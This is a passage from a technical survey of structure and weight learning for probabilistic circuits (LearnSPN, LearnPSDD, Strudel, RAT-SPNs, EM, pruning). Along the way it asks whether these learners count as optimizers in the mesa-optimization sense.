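| Accidents | 111 | −30.04 | −26.32 | −26.98 |
| BBC | 1,058 | −250.69 | −257.86 | −248.93 |

These are average log-likelihoods per test row. ID-SPN scored higher than LearnSPN on all 20 datasets, significantly so on 11. It scored significantly higher than WinMine on 13 and significantly lower on 4. But Ghandi and colleagues point out that ID-SPN's circuits are orders of magnitude larger than LearnSPN's.

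Rooshenas and Lowd also timed ID-SPN's queries. Queries on WinMine's networks required Gibbs sampling, which estimates probabilities from a long series of random samples. For queries about 90% of the variables given the other 10%, ID-SPN took 171 milliseconds on average, compared with 2,021 for 1,000 rounds of sampling. ID-SPN's answers were significantly more accurate in 95 of 100 comparisons across datasets and query sizes. On the Accidents data, WinMine had the better model but gave much worse answers to these queries, with a log-likelihood of −0.58 per variable against ID-SPN's −0.23. More sampling would probably narrow that gap, but the queries would take even longer.

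### Why the likelihood tends to rise

LearnSPN never calculates the likelihood of the whole circuit, yet Ghandi and colleagues argue that it greedily maximizes it. They imagine stopping the algorithm after any step and finishing the circuit at once, by treating the columns in every unfinished piece as independent. They then consider how each kind of step changes the likelihood of this finished circuit:

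- Adding a leaf changes nothing, because finishing the circuit would have added it anyway.
- Adding a product node changes nothing either. The columns already counted as independent, and grouping the factors of a product does not alter the result.
- Adding a sum node replaces one independent model with a weighted average of several. The likelihood rises or stays the same, provided that the clustering is at least as good as no clustering.

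All the gains therefore come from sum nodes, and the argument depends on that proviso. Soft clustering, which can divide a row among clusters, can always avoid making the model worse, because giving half of every row to each of two clusters reproduces the old model. For hard clustering, which puts every row in a single cluster, the paper proposes moving all copies of one arbitrary record into their own cluster and concludes that this improves the model.

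That step can fail. In the 100-row table, giving the ten rows with X = 0 and Y = 1 their own cluster lowers the total log-likelihood from −138.6 to −145.9. Each cluster fits its own rows better than the old model did, but the sum node multiplies the clusters' probabilities by 0.1 and 0.9, which lowers the log-likelihood by more than the better fit raises it.

For binary variables, the argument holds if we split the rows by the value of one variable. This split gains half the sum of that variable's G statistics with all the other variables, and G is never negative. A hard clustering that does no harm therefore always exists, but EM and k-means are not guaranteed to find it.

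Even the repaired result applies only to the training data, and it assumes that each leaf fits its data as closely as possible. The algorithm needs a threshold and a penalty because training likelihood can keep rising while predictions for new rows get worse. A procedure that never lowers training likelihood may also stop at a circuit whose likelihood is far below the best possible.

### Early mistakes are permanent

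Each call of LearnSPN receives only its own piece of the table. It cannot recover rows or columns that an earlier split put in another piece, and no later step rejoins the pieces.

A bad row cut can make LearnSPN miss a real dependence, because G shrinks in proportion to the number of rows. Suppose LearnSPN divides the 100 rows by an irrelevant difference into ten equal pieces, each with counts of 4, 1, 1 and 4. G is then only about 3.9 in each piece, below the 6.6 or so required at a threshold of 0.01. LearnSPN would therefore treat X and Y as independent in every piece and lose the 19.3 nats it could have gained.

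LearnSPN can make a bad column cut because it tests only pairs of variables. Suppose X and Y are independent coin flips, and Z equals 1 when exactly one of them does. Any two of the three variables are independent, but together they determine the third. LearnSPN therefore detects no dependence and puts all three under a product node, which lowers the log-likelihood by 69.3 nats per 100 rows. Separating the rows by X first would gain nothing at that step. But Y and Z would then be identical in one half of the table and opposite in the other, and separating each half by Y would gain the full 69.3 nats. An algorithm that looked two steps ahead would find these splits. Vergari and colleagues note that the first call always makes a row cut, which may prevent the mistake at the root but not further down.

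They recommend allowing at most two clusters per call. The algorithm then splits the rows into fewer groups at a time and tests for independence more often, and it can still divide the rows again later.

Ghandi and colleagues' alternative, SoftLearn, makes the row cuts less final by giving each row a weight in every cluster, based on how well the row fits there. It passes these weights down the circuit, so every part is learned from all the data. In their illustration, the data come from two groups whose values of X average −0.5 and 0.5, but the first clustering wrongly cuts the rows at X = 0. Even if every later cut is perfect, LearnSPN ends up with four leaves for X, with averages of about −1, −0.7, 0.6 and 1. SoftLearn's four leaves all have averages within 0.03 of −0.5 or 0.5.

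On the 20 binary datasets, SoftLearn scored higher than the original LearnSPN circuits on 14 and higher than a newer implementation on 14, but it beat both on only 11. It also beat the newer implementation on all six datasets that mix numbers and categories. Most gains were small, such as −56.49 against −56.82 on Netflix. The comparison with the newer implementation is more reliable because the same team ran both programs. For the original circuits, the team used published scores. One of these, −75.98 on Jester, differs from the −53.48 that Rooshenas and Lowd give for the same model, though SoftLearn's −53.00 is better than either.

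### Does LearnSPN pursue a goal?

LearnSPN's row clustering is a small-scale optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because EM adjusts the clusters to raise an explicit score, the penalized likelihood. The G-test, which programmers normally think of as a test of independence, also compares a possible gain in likelihood with a cutoff. Together, these steps tend to raise the whole circuit's likelihood, which is a reason to call the entire procedure a search for a well-fitting model.

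The case against the label is that nothing in LearnSPN works toward that result as a whole. Vergari and colleagues stress that it never explicitly computes the likelihood of the data. *Learning Selective Sum-Product Networks* lists it among methods that "optimize some local criterion" instead of a global score. *Bayesian Learning of Sum-Product Networks* (Trapp, Peharz and colleagues, 2019) describes most such learners as "somewhat ad-hoc" and based on intuition. LearnSPN holds one partial circuit at a time, keeps no alternatives to it, and does not estimate how a cut will affect later ones. It also represents nothing outside the table, so it would treat a column recording whether patients survived exactly like a column about coughing.

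"Greedy optimizer" therefore seems accurate, while "goal-directed search" suggests more planning than the algorithm does. In the coin-flip example, LearnSPN cannot make a cut that gains nothing immediately in order to gain 69.3 nats one step later, so it has no means of carrying out a longer plan. The relocation argument is right that some optimization takes place in training, but here that optimization doesn't look beyond the next step.

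MAP queries on the finished circuit may still need some search, because the clusters usually overlap, which makes the circuit non-deterministic. Suppose three clusters have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first always produces outcome A while the other two always produce B. Replacing the sum with a maximum selects A, at 0.4, although B has a total probability of 0.6.

More deliberate search often happens in choosing LearnSPN's threshold and other settings. People usually learn a circuit with each combination of settings and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. Unlike LearnSPN's greedy splitting, this search keeps alternatives and compares complete circuits. Ghandi and colleagues tried nine combinations with each of two clustering methods.

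The table that LearnSPN learns from may also change between runs. *Hyperparameter Optimization via Interacting with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) uses LearnSPN to search for good settings for other machine-learning models, and learns a new circuit after obtaining new results. The circuit helps choose which settings to try next, so its output affects the rows that LearnSPN later receives. LearnSPN still only fits those rows, while the surrounding program searches for better settings. Other learners compare complete circuits within the algorithm itself and give each candidate an explicit score.

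## Searching over whole circuits with an explicit score

Some learners search in the textbook sense, starting from a complete circuit, trying small edits, scoring the results and keeping the best. Geh and Mauá, in *Fast And Accurate Learning of Probabilistic Circuits by Random Projections* (2021), contrast these learners with LearnSPN, which never scores a complete circuit. One simple family of models doesn't need this kind of search, because a fast algorithm finds the best member directly.

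### The best tree

A Chow–Liu tree is a Bayesian network in which every variable except one has exactly one parent. Chow and Liu showed in 1968 how to find the tree with the highest likelihood. Their method measures the dependence between two variables by their mutual information:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This equals LearnSPN's G statistic divided by twice the number of rows. The 100-row table with G ≈ 38.5 therefore has a mutual information of about 0.193 nats. With the best-fitting probabilities, the average log-likelihood of a tree T is

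$$\sum_{(i,j)\in T} I(X_i;X_j)\;-\;\sum_i H(X_i)$$

where the entropy H measures how unpredictable a variable is on its own. The second sum is the same for every tree, so the best tree is the one whose links have the largest total mutual information.

To find it, the algorithm goes through the pairs from strongest to weakest and links each pair unless the link would close a loop. Suppose the mutual information is 0.20 for fever and cough, 0.15 for cough and fatigue, and 0.12 for fever and fatigue. The algorithm links the first two pairs and skips the third.

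Like LearnSPN, this procedure is greedy, but its early choices are never mistakes. If a tree lacks the strongest link, adding that link closes a loop, and removing any other link in the loop leaves a tree at least as good. For twenty variables, the algorithm finds the best of about 2.6 × 10²³ possible trees using only the 190 pairwise values. The best tree may still fit badly. In the earlier example of two coin flips and a third variable that records whether they differ, every pair has zero mutual information, so no tree does better than treating all three as independent.

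### Which problem is hard

Small changes to the problem remove this guarantee. If the tree must be a single path, swapping one link for another can give a variable three neighbors, and finding the best path is NP-hard. Finding the best polytree, in which a variable can have several parents but the links form no loops, is also NP-hard. But Dasgupta proved in *Learning Polytrees* (1999) that the best tree with at most one parent per variable approximates the best polytree well.

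*Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete* (Chickering, 1996) shows that for general Bayesian networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether any network with at most K parents per variable has a posterior probability above a given threshold, even for K = 2. The proof used a complicated prior and a single record, so learning from plenty of data might still have been easy.

*Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Heckerman and Meek, 2004) ruled that out. The paper assumes that the learner knows the true distribution and asks whether any network with at most d parameters can represent it exactly. Answering this is NP-hard even if no variable may have more than three parents. It stays hard if the learner can also get an instant answer to any question about which variables are independent.

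These theorems concern Bayesian networks, and the hardness of learning circuits is less settled. Rahman and Gogate, in *Merging Strategies for Sum-Product Networks* (2016), call learning a sum-product network NP-hard but give no proof. Yang, Gala and Peharz (2023), in *Bayesian Structure Scores for Probabilistic Circuits*, describe finding the best deterministic circuit as "presumably NP-hard". In practice, circuit learners use local search.

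### Scoring the cost of a query

Lowd and Domingos, in *Learning Arithmetic Circuits* (2008), set the pattern for these searches. Their learner starts with a circuit that treats all variables as independent. In each round it considers every allowed way to make one variable's distribution depend on another variable, and applies the edit that most improves

$$\text{score}=\ln P(\text{data}\mid C)-k_e\,n_e-k_p\,n_p$$

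where nₑ is the number of edges in the circuit C, nₚ is the number of parameters, and the k's are penalties. It stops when no single edit improves the score. The edge penalty matters because two edits with the same gain in likelihood can differ greatly in how much they slow down queries.

On data about visits to 294 areas of Microsoft's website, the learner took 8 hours and reached an average log-likelihood of −9.85. WinMine, the Bayesian network learner from the previous section, reached −9.69 in two minutes. But a query took 91 milliseconds on the circuit, while Gibbs sampling on WinMine's network took between 1.9 seconds and 26 minutes, depending on the number of samples. The circuit's answers were also more accurate, except for queries about very few variables. Here the extra work in training clearly replaces work at query time, but that work is sampling, which isn't directed toward a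 goal either.

### LearnPSDD: splitting and cloning

Liang, Bekker and Van den Broeck introduced LearnPSDD in *Learning the Structure of Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2017). These diagrams, or PSDDs, are circuits that are both deterministic and structured-decomposable. LearnPSDD first builds a vtree that keeps strongly dependent variables close together, then improves an initial circuit with two kinds of edit:

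- A split replaces one product node with two copies, one for each value of a chosen variable. For example, one copy might cover patients with a fever and the other patients without.
- A clone copies a node that has several parents and connects some of them to the copy. If flu patients and cold patients share a node for coughing, cloning it allows each group its own probability.

Each round considers at most one split per product and one clone per sum node. The algorithm makes the edit with the highest gain in log-likelihood per unit of added size:

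$$\text{score}=\frac{\ln L(\text{new})-\ln L(\text{old})}{\text{size}(\text{new})-\text{size}(\text{old})}$$

An edit affects only a small part of the circuit, so the program can store most scores and reuse them in later rounds.

This ratio can favor a different edit than Lowd and Domingos's score does. Suppose one edit gains 40 nats and adds 20 edges, while another gains 15 nats and adds 5 edges. LearnPSDD would choose the second, which gains 3 nats per edge, over the first, which gains 2. With a penalty of 1 nat per edge, Lowd and Domingos's learner would choose the first, because 40 − 20 = 20 is more than 15 − 5 = 10.

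Neither a split nor a clone can lower the training likelihood if the algorithm refits the weights, because the larger circuit can still represent the old distribution. LearnPSDD therefore stops when the likelihood no longer improves on a validation set, which is data it doesn't train on.

The edits also preserve any logical constraints in the initial circuit, so the search can start from a circuit compiled from those constraints. In the Adult dataset, 125 binary variables encode 14 original ones, and many combinations are impossible because each original variable has exactly one value. LearnPSDD without these constraints scored −18.41. A circuit compiled from the constraints, with fitted weights but no structure search, scored −14.14. LearnPSDD improved it to −12.86, so most of the total gain came from constraints supplied before the search.

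LearnPSDD compares explicit candidates by an explicit score, so it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer more clearly than LearnSPN does. This makes it better evidence for the argument that search moves from inference into training. But the score depends only on stored rows and circuit size, and MAP queries need no further search because the finished circuit is deterministic.

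### Strudel: editing without scoring each candidate

Scoring is slow. On the Netflix data, LearnPSDD took 52 seconds per edit and over 14 hours in total. Dang, Vergari and Van den Broeck, in *Strudel* (2020), remove most of this work. Their algorithm learns a Chow–Liu tree, compiles it into a circuit and takes the vtree from the result. It then makes only splits, and picks each one with two quick rules:

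1. Choose the edge below a sum node that the most training rows use. In a deterministic circuit, each row that reaches a sum node continues to only one child, so this just requires counting.
2. Among the variables below that edge, choose the one with the highest total mutual information with the others, measured on the rows that use the edge.

No candidate's likelihood is needed for either rule. The likelihood matters only for stopping, which happens after 100 edits without improvement.

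| Dataset | LearnPSDD: log-likelihood | Strudel: log-likelihood | LearnPSDD: size | Strudel: size | LearnPSDD: seconds | Strudel: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | −58.53 | −58.68 | 10,997 | 27,173 | 51,301 | 436 |
| Accidents | −28.29 | −29.46 | 8,418 | 75,363 | 29,664 | 3,394 |
| DNA | −83.02 | −87.10 | 3,068 | 17,507 | 595 | 87 |
| Ad | −20.13 | −16.52 | 12,238 | 13,152 | 3,749 | 301 |

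Strudel was at least as accurate as LearnPSDD on 10 of the 20 standard datasets and faster on all 20. (It was at least as accurate as LearnPSDD's originally published results on 16, but Dang and colleagues got better results when they reran LearnPSDD.) Strudel's circuits were larger on 19 datasets because its rules don't penalize size.

Averaged over the datasets, Strudel reached a given accuracy in fewer edits than LearnPSDD, but it often made more edits in total. Dividing the total times by the times per edit suggests that LearnPSDD made about 980 edits and Strudel 1,450 on Netflix, and about 550 and 4,200 on Accidents. On the Microsoft website data, Strudel reached its best circuit only about three edits after the Chow–Liu tree.

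The second rule mainly keeps circuits small. Choosing the variable at random gave slightly better accuracy on average but made the circuits 10 to 100 times larger.

The coin-flip example shows how much the starting point can matter. Lowd and Domingos's learner would stop immediately because no single edit gains anything. Strudel starts from a Chow–Liu tree, which fits no better but, as a circuit, already branches on one of the three variables. Splitting on a second variable can then capture part of the dependence and gain 34.7 nats per 100 rows, so Strudel can find this improvement in one edit, without looking ahead.

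### Averaging over the weights

Yang and colleagues replace size penalties with a Bayesian structure score. Instead of asking how well a structure G fits with its best weights θ, the score averages the likelihood over all possible weights:

$$B(G)=\int p(\theta\mid G)\prod_{x\in D}p(x\mid\theta,G)\,d\theta$$

Here D is the data and p(θ | G) is a prior, a distribution over the weights before seeing any data. Adding weights usually improves the best fit, but it also adds many settings that fit badly, which lower the average. In the 100-row table with counts of 40, 10, 10 and 40, modeling the dependence between X and Y raises the best log-likelihood by 19.3 nats. With a prior that makes every probability equally likely, the Bayesian score rises by only 17.4 nats, a penalty of 1.9 nats for the extra weight.

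The integral is easy to compute only for deterministic circuits, where each row's probability is a single product of weights and leaf values. Multiplying over all rows raises each weight to the number of rows that used it, and the integral breaks into a separate one for each sum node and leaf. For a sum node with a standard Dirichlet prior, the result is

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{\Gamma(n+\alpha)}\prod_k\frac{\Gamma(n_k+\alpha_k)}{\Gamma(\alpha_k)}$$

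where nₖ rows use child k, n is their total, αₖ describes the prior, α is the sum of the αₖ, and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. In a non-deterministic circuit with one sum node, two children and 100 rows, multiplying out the likelihood gives 2¹⁰⁰ terms. The method also requires that changing the weights never changes which child a row uses.

Yang and colleagues use the score to learn cutset networks, which are decision trees with a Chow–Liu tree at each leaf. The algorithm considers up to ten variables to branch on, learns two new Chow–Liu trees for each, and keeps the best branching if it improves the score. They also test the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a simpler score that subtracts half the logarithm of the number of rows from the log-likelihood for each parameter.

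Both scores use all the training data, with no validation set or tuning. On Netflix, the Bayesian score reached −58.82 in 4.7 seconds and BIC reached −58.65 in 4.1 seconds, while Strudel took 966 seconds to reach −58.66. ID-SPN did about 2 nats better but took 2,485 seconds. On most of the 20 datasets, no other method in the comparison was both faster and more accurate than either score.

The BBC data are an exception. Search with the Bayesian score selected a circuit with 58,849 parameters and a test log-likelihood of −320.05, while search with BIC selected one with 10,551 parameters that reached −268.86. The original cutset algorithm did better than both, with 6,337 parameters and −259.87. The Bayesian score probably did worse because most words are absent from most articles. With the prior in these experiments, an extra parameter for a word that never appears in a group lowers the score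 by less than 1 nat, compared with about 3.8 under BIC. Averaging over weights can therefore still allow overfitting under some priors.

### Different scores, different circuits

The choice of score matters most when the evidence is weak. In the 100-row table with counts of 30, 20, 20 and 30, X and Y agree in 60 rows. A learner has to decide whether to model this dependence, which would add one weight and, we assume, five edges.

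| Score | Change from modeling the dependence (nats) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training log-likelihood | +2.01 | Model it |
| Penalty of 0.5 nats per edge | −0.49 | Leave it out |
| Bayesian score, all probabilities equally likely | +0.57 | Model it |
| Bayesian score, Yang and colleagues' prior | −3.0 | Leave it out |
| BIC | −0.29 | Leave it out |
| 20 validation rows, 12 of which agree | +0.40 | Model it |
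| 20 validation rows, 10 of which agree | −0.41 | Leave it out |

The two Bayesian scores disagree because Yang and colleagues' prior favors probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the probabilities here are 0.4 and 0.6. People choose the penalty or prior before the search begins, so the circuit the search selects depends partly on that choice and not only on the data.

### Overfitting to the selection score

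A search can also overfit to a validation set, because any score computed from a finite sample depends partly on luck, and choosing the highest score also selects for luck. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes experiments by Cawley and Talbot in which heavy optimization on validation data produced models that did well on that data but worse on new data.

In the example above, if X and Y are independent and each equals 1 half the time, there is still about a 25% chance that they agree in at least 12 of 20 validation rows, and the learner would then accept a dependence that doesn't exist. With ten unrelated pairs like this, all with the same misleading training counts, the chance of accepting at least one false dependence rises to about 94%.

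How much this matters depends on how often the learner uses the validation set. LearnPSDD chooses its edits on training data and uses validation data only to decide when to stop. One version of Rahman and Gogate's method, which shrinks a finished circuit by merging similar parts, accepts a merge whenever validation accuracy improves, so chance can affect the result at many more points. Tuning a learner's settings on the same validation data adds to the problem.

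A more powerful search is not necessarily safer, because examining more candidates also turns up more that score well by chance. A separate test set can reveal the problem if nobody uses it to choose between circuits. Another response is to avoid committing to a single circuit. For example, *SymCircuit* (Ju, 2026) trains a policy to sample structures from an approximate posterior. A third option is to skip choosing a structure almost entirely, by generating a large circuit at random and training only its weights.

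## Training the weights of large random circuits

Fixing the structure in advance removes the explicit search over structures, but a large circuit still contains many smaller ones, because giving an edge below a sum node a weight of zero has the same effect as deleting it. A sum node with ten children, for example, has 1,023 possible sets of active children. Training the weights can therefore partly replace structure learning, depending on which connections the circuit has to begin with.

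### Starting with a dense circuit

Poon and Domingos (2011), in *Sum-Product Networks: A New Deep Architecture*, proposed a learning algorithm that generates a large circuit, adjusts its weights until the log-likelihood stops improving, and then deletes every edge whose weight is zero. Only edges below sum nodes have weights, so the deletions preserve smoothness and decomposability.

For images, they gave every rectangle of pixels its own sum nodes, with products for every way of cutting it in two. A 64-by-64 image contains over four million rectangles, so they cut large rectangles only along the edges of 4-by-4 blocks, which leaves about 44,000 rectangles. They also penalized every non-zero weight, much as Lowd and Domingos's learner penalizes every edge.

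The circuits were tested by hiding half of each image and having them fill it in. With the left half hidden, their mean squared error across 101 categories of pictures was 3,551, compared with 4,234 for the best of four other methods. However, the completions often looked blocky.

These circuits had 36 layers, and neither plain gradient descent nor ordinary EM trained such deep circuits well. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change to it would improve the score. Poon and Domingos found that these changes shrink toward zero as the number of layers grows, and that EM's updates shrink too.

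In ordinary EM, each record in effect gives the root one unit of credit, and each sum node divides its credit among its children according to how much each contributes to the record's probability. About half of the 36 layers are sums. If 18 sum nodes along a path each split their credit equally between two children, the last child receives 1/262,144 of a unit.

For each record, hard EM gives all the credit at a sum node to the child that contributes most. Each child's weight is then its share of the records assigned this way, so updates near the leaves are as large as those near the root. This worked, and running ordinary EM afterwards did not improve the results. Hard EM also makes the selection explicit, because every sum node that a record reaches compares its children and selects the one that contributes most.

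### Random structures

Peharz, Trapp and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks*, went further and generated the structure at random. Their RAT-SPNs ("random and tensorized") come from a procedure that never looks at the data:

1. Divide the variables at random into two halves, divide each half again, and continue to a chosen depth.
2. Start again from the full set of variables with new random splits, and repeat this up to 40 times or so.
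3. Give each of the smallest groups of variables several leaves, and each larger group several sum nodes.
4. For each split, multiply every node of one half by every node of the other, and connect all these products to every sum node of the group that was split.

With 20 nodes per group, a split produces 400 products and 8,000 weights. The regular pattern lets a program store nodes and weights in tensors, the rectangular arrays of numbers that deep-learning software handles efficiently.

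An image of 28 by 28 pixels can be divided into two halves in about 10²³⁴ ways, and a circuit with 40 repetitions includes 40 of them. The generator does not compare these splits, so only the weights are optimized. Peharz and colleagues trained them with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They did not have the problem with gradients that Poon and Domingos had, perhaps because of the adaptive steps and because the circuits had at most eight layers.

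Training minimizes a combination of two scores:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{nLL}$$

CE, the cross-entropy, is low when the circuit gives high probability to the correct label, such as the digit in an image. nLL is the negative log-likelihood of the image and label together, divided by the number of pixels. With λ = 1, training rewards only correct labels, so the circuit's distribution over images may be poor.

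Peharz and colleagues compared RAT-SPNs with ordinary fully connected neural networks. The last column shows the same kind of network trained without two standard techniques that had no equivalent for circuits.

| Test accuracy (%) | RAT-SPN | Ordinary network | Simpler training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.19 | 98.32 | 98.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.52 | 90.81 | 89.81 |
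| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 47.8 | 49.05 | 48.81 |

These results date from 2018, and neither kind of model used information about which pixels were next to each other. The results are also the best values on the test set, which may make all the models look slightly better than they were. Still, they showed that a random circuit could classify almost as well as an ordinary network.

Circuits had a clear advantage over ordinary networks when pixels were missing, because circuits can marginalize the missing pixels. A RAT-SPN trained further with λ = 0.2 classified 97.58% of complete MNIST images correctly, and was far more accurate than the ordinary networks when more than 60% of the pixels were missing.

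Some search took place outside the training algorithm. Peharz and colleagues tried two depths, two numbers of repetitions, four numbers of nodes per group, four dropout rates for inputs and four for sums, giving up to 256 combinations. Dropout ignores randomly chosen inputs or nodes during training to reduce overfitting. They tuned the ordinary networks over a similar grid.

Picking the best of 256 settings is at most 8 bits of optimization by Hubinger and colleagues' measure, far less than fitting the 8.5 million weights in the most accurate MNIST circuit. But the choice of settings still mattered, because no RAT-SPN reached 97% accuracy on MNIST without dropout.

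### An update that never lowers the likelihood

EM later became a standard way of training large circuits, including with ordinary rather than hard updates. Liu and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning*, write the update in terms of circuit flow, which is the credit described above. The flow into the root is 1 for every record x. A sum node n passes its flow on to child c in proportion to the child's contribution:

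$$F_{n,c}(x)=F_n(x)\,\frac{\theta_{n,c}\,p_c(x)}{p_n(x)}$$

A product node passes its full flow to every child, and a node with several parents adds up what it receives. The new weight is the child's share of the node's total flow over the data:

$$\theta'_{n,c}=\frac{\sum_x F_{n,c}(x)}{\sum_{c'}\sum_x F_{n,c'}(x)}$$

In the two-variable circuit from the start, the left branch has weight 0.6 and the right branch 0.4. X and Y are both 1 in the first of the two records and both 0 in the second. The first record's probability is 0.432 from the left branch plus 0.024 from the right, so the left branch receives 94.7% of the flow. For the second record it receives 5.1%. The two shares average 49.9%, so the left weight falls from 0.6 to 0.499. This raises the average log-likelihood from −1.115 to −1.090 nats with the leaves unchanged.

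An update over the full dataset can never lower the training likelihood. To see why, let z stand for a choice of one child at each sum node. For any new weights,

$$\ln p_{\text{new}}(x)\;\ge\;\sum_z p_{\text{old}}(z\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x,z)}{p_{\text{old}}(z\mid x)}$$

and the two sides are equal if the new weights are the same as the old ones. EM picks the weights that make the right side, averaged over the data, as large as possible. The left side must be at least that large, so it cannot end up below its starting value.

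As with LearnSPN, the training likelihood may end up far below the best possible even if it never falls. Suppose a circuit for the 100-row table used to explain LearnSPN starts with two identical branches, each giving X and Y a probability of 0.5. Both branches assign the same probability to any given row, so EM never makes them differ, and the total log-likelihood stays at −138.6 when −119.4 is possible. Random starting values avoid this problem. EM also cannot bring back an edge whose weight has reached zero, because its flow is then zero for every record.

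Full EM has to process the whole dataset before each update, which is slow when there are millions of records. Updating after a small batch is faster, but a batch may contain nothing relevant to some parts of the circuit. Liu and Van den Broeck show that both EM and gradient ascent maximize the same straight-line approximation of the log-likelihood, but penalize changes differently. Gradient ascent penalizes the squared change in the log-weights, while EM penalizes the change in the circuit's distribution. For small batches, they increase EM's penalty, which gives

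$$\theta'_{n,c}\;\propto\;T_n\,\theta_{n,c}+\alpha\,F_{n,c}$$

Here Tₙ is the probability of reaching node n when sampling from the circuit, F is now the average flow over the batch, and α sets the step size. A node that matters little for the batch therefore keeps nearly the same weights. In one example, a circuit mixes two bell curves and the batch is a single value near the left one. Under the new rule, the effective step size is about 5,000 times larger for the left part of the circuit than for the right, while an earlier rule changed both at the same rate. On patches of ImageNet photographs, the new rule reached a higher validation likelihood than full EM, the earlier rule or Adam.

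### Faster and larger circuits

RAT-SPNs ran about ten times slower than ordinary networks of similar size. Peharz, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Einsum Networks*, reduced this cost by combining the products and sums for each split into a single operation:

$$S_k=\sum_{i,j}W_{kij}\,N_i\,N'_j$$

N and N′ are the values of the K nodes on each side of the split, and W holds the weights. Probabilities of large records are so small that programs store their logarithms, and earlier implementations needed K³ exponentials to add up the probabilities. Einsum networks need only 2K exponentials, which for K = 40 is 80 instead of 64,000. They also save memory by never storing the products. They were up to 100 times faster, and for the first time circuits could learn from large sets of photographs of faces and house numbers. PyJuice, a software library from 2024, allowed fast training on graphics processors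 for a wider range of circuits.

These circuits are fast, but some queries still require search. Peharz and colleagues point out that finding the most probable setting of the variables is NP-hard because the circuits are not deterministic.

The next obstacle was the number of weights. Connecting every one of h nodes in one layer to every one of h sum nodes in the next takes h² weights. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) replace this dense connection with two sparser steps. They arrange the h nodes in a square grid, mix the values within each column, and then mix the results within each row. Every input can still affect every output, but the number of weights falls to 2h^{3/2}, which is 256 times fewer when h = 262,144.

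Most of their text experiments used hidden Markov models, which are circuits that read a sequence one position at a time and summarize the past in a hidden state. The sparser connections let them increase the number of hidden states from 32,768 to 524,288. Lower scores in the table are better. The last column gives the best diffusion model in each comparison. Diffusion models are neural networks that generate data by gradually removing noise.

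| Data and measure | Best other circuit | Monarch circuit | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text8, bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | at most 1.47 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 320.8 | 190.3 | at most 40.2 |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, bits per color value | 5.08 | 4.62 | 3.72 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, bits per color value | 5.05 | 4.33 | 3.40 |

A model with a perplexity of 190 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 190 equally likely tokens (words or parts of words). Circuits have therefore come close to diffusion models on single characters but remain far behind on words and images.

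The starting weights also mattered. Zhang and colleagues trained an even sparser version of the same design with 32,768 hidden states, which reached 1.81 bits per character when started from a product of smaller trained circuits and 1.88 when started from random weights.

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues found that circuits still lagged behind Transformers, the networks used in large language models, at predicting text. One cause is that a circuit's prediction is a weighted average of a fixed set of distributions over the vocabulary. The average can give a token more than 50% only if at least one of those distributions does, and no distribution can do that for two tokens. A hidden Markov model with 128 states can therefore give more than 50% to at most 128 different tokens across all contexts, out of 50,257 in these experiments. A Transformer has no such limit because it computes a score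 for each token and then exponentiates it.

Zhao and colleagues gave a hidden Markov model an output layer like a Transformer's. The modified model did about as well as a small Transformer on the Penn Treebank, a standard text dataset, but not on a larger dataset. Because this layer does not consist of sums and products, the model can no longer answer every marginal query in a single pass.

### Pruning a trained circuit

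A trained circuit often uses few of its edges. In *Sparse Probabilistic Circuits via Pruning and Growing*, Dang, Liu and Van den Broeck (2022) examined a circuit for MNIST with 2.18 million parameters and found that 95% of them were close to zero. They then looked for the best way to choose which edges to remove.

Flow measures how important a child is to the whole circuit, while weight, an obvious criterion for choosing which edges to remove, measures only how important the child is to one sum node. In one example, a record has a probability of 0.120. Removing an edge with a weight of 0.1 lowers this to 0.114, while removing an edge with a weight of 0.2, which carries less of the record's flow, raises it to 0.147 after the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

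Flow also limits how much damage pruning can do. Removing edges that together carry a fraction F of a record's flow lowers its log-likelihood by at most

$$-\ln(1-F)$$

which is about 0.01 nats when F is 1%. Dang and colleagues removed 80% to 98% of the parameters of various circuits while lowering the log-likelihood by at most 1%. That may be more than it sounds. If a record's log-likelihood is −100 nats, a drop of 1% divides its probability by about 2.7. On the Netflix data discussed earlier, the whole difference between LearnSPN and ID-SPN is only 1.7%.

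Pruning cannot make a circuit more expressive, so the method combines it with growing, which copies every node and adds noise to the copied weights. This makes the circuit four times as large, and further training lets the copies specialize. A few rounds of pruning and growing improved the log-likelihood by 2% to 10%. *REASON* (2026), a design for speeding up this kind of computation, also uses flow to decide which edges to prune.

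Dang and colleagues call pruning "an implicit structure learning step". There is a good case for this, because the data determine the flows, and the flows determine which edges survive. In a RAT-SPN, weights near zero can eliminate an entire random split, so training can select among the 40 variable groupings supplied by the generator.

However, the surviving edges may not be special, because the hidden states of a large circuit are interchangeable before training. Different random starting weights could produce different surviving edges and an equally good model. Monarch circuits use a sparse pattern not derived from the data, and on Text8 they reached 1.57 bits per character, compared with 2.60 for circuits that Zhang and colleagues pruned and grew. Much of that gap is probably due to size, since irregular connections are difficult to run efficiently and the pruned circuits could not grow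 as large. Still, the Monarch result shows that a circuit can do well even when its connections aren't selected individually.

A more basic limit is that pruning can only remove parts of the circuit. If every product in a circuit splits the variables according to the same vtree, no setting of the weights can change how the variables are grouped.

### When the layout is wrong

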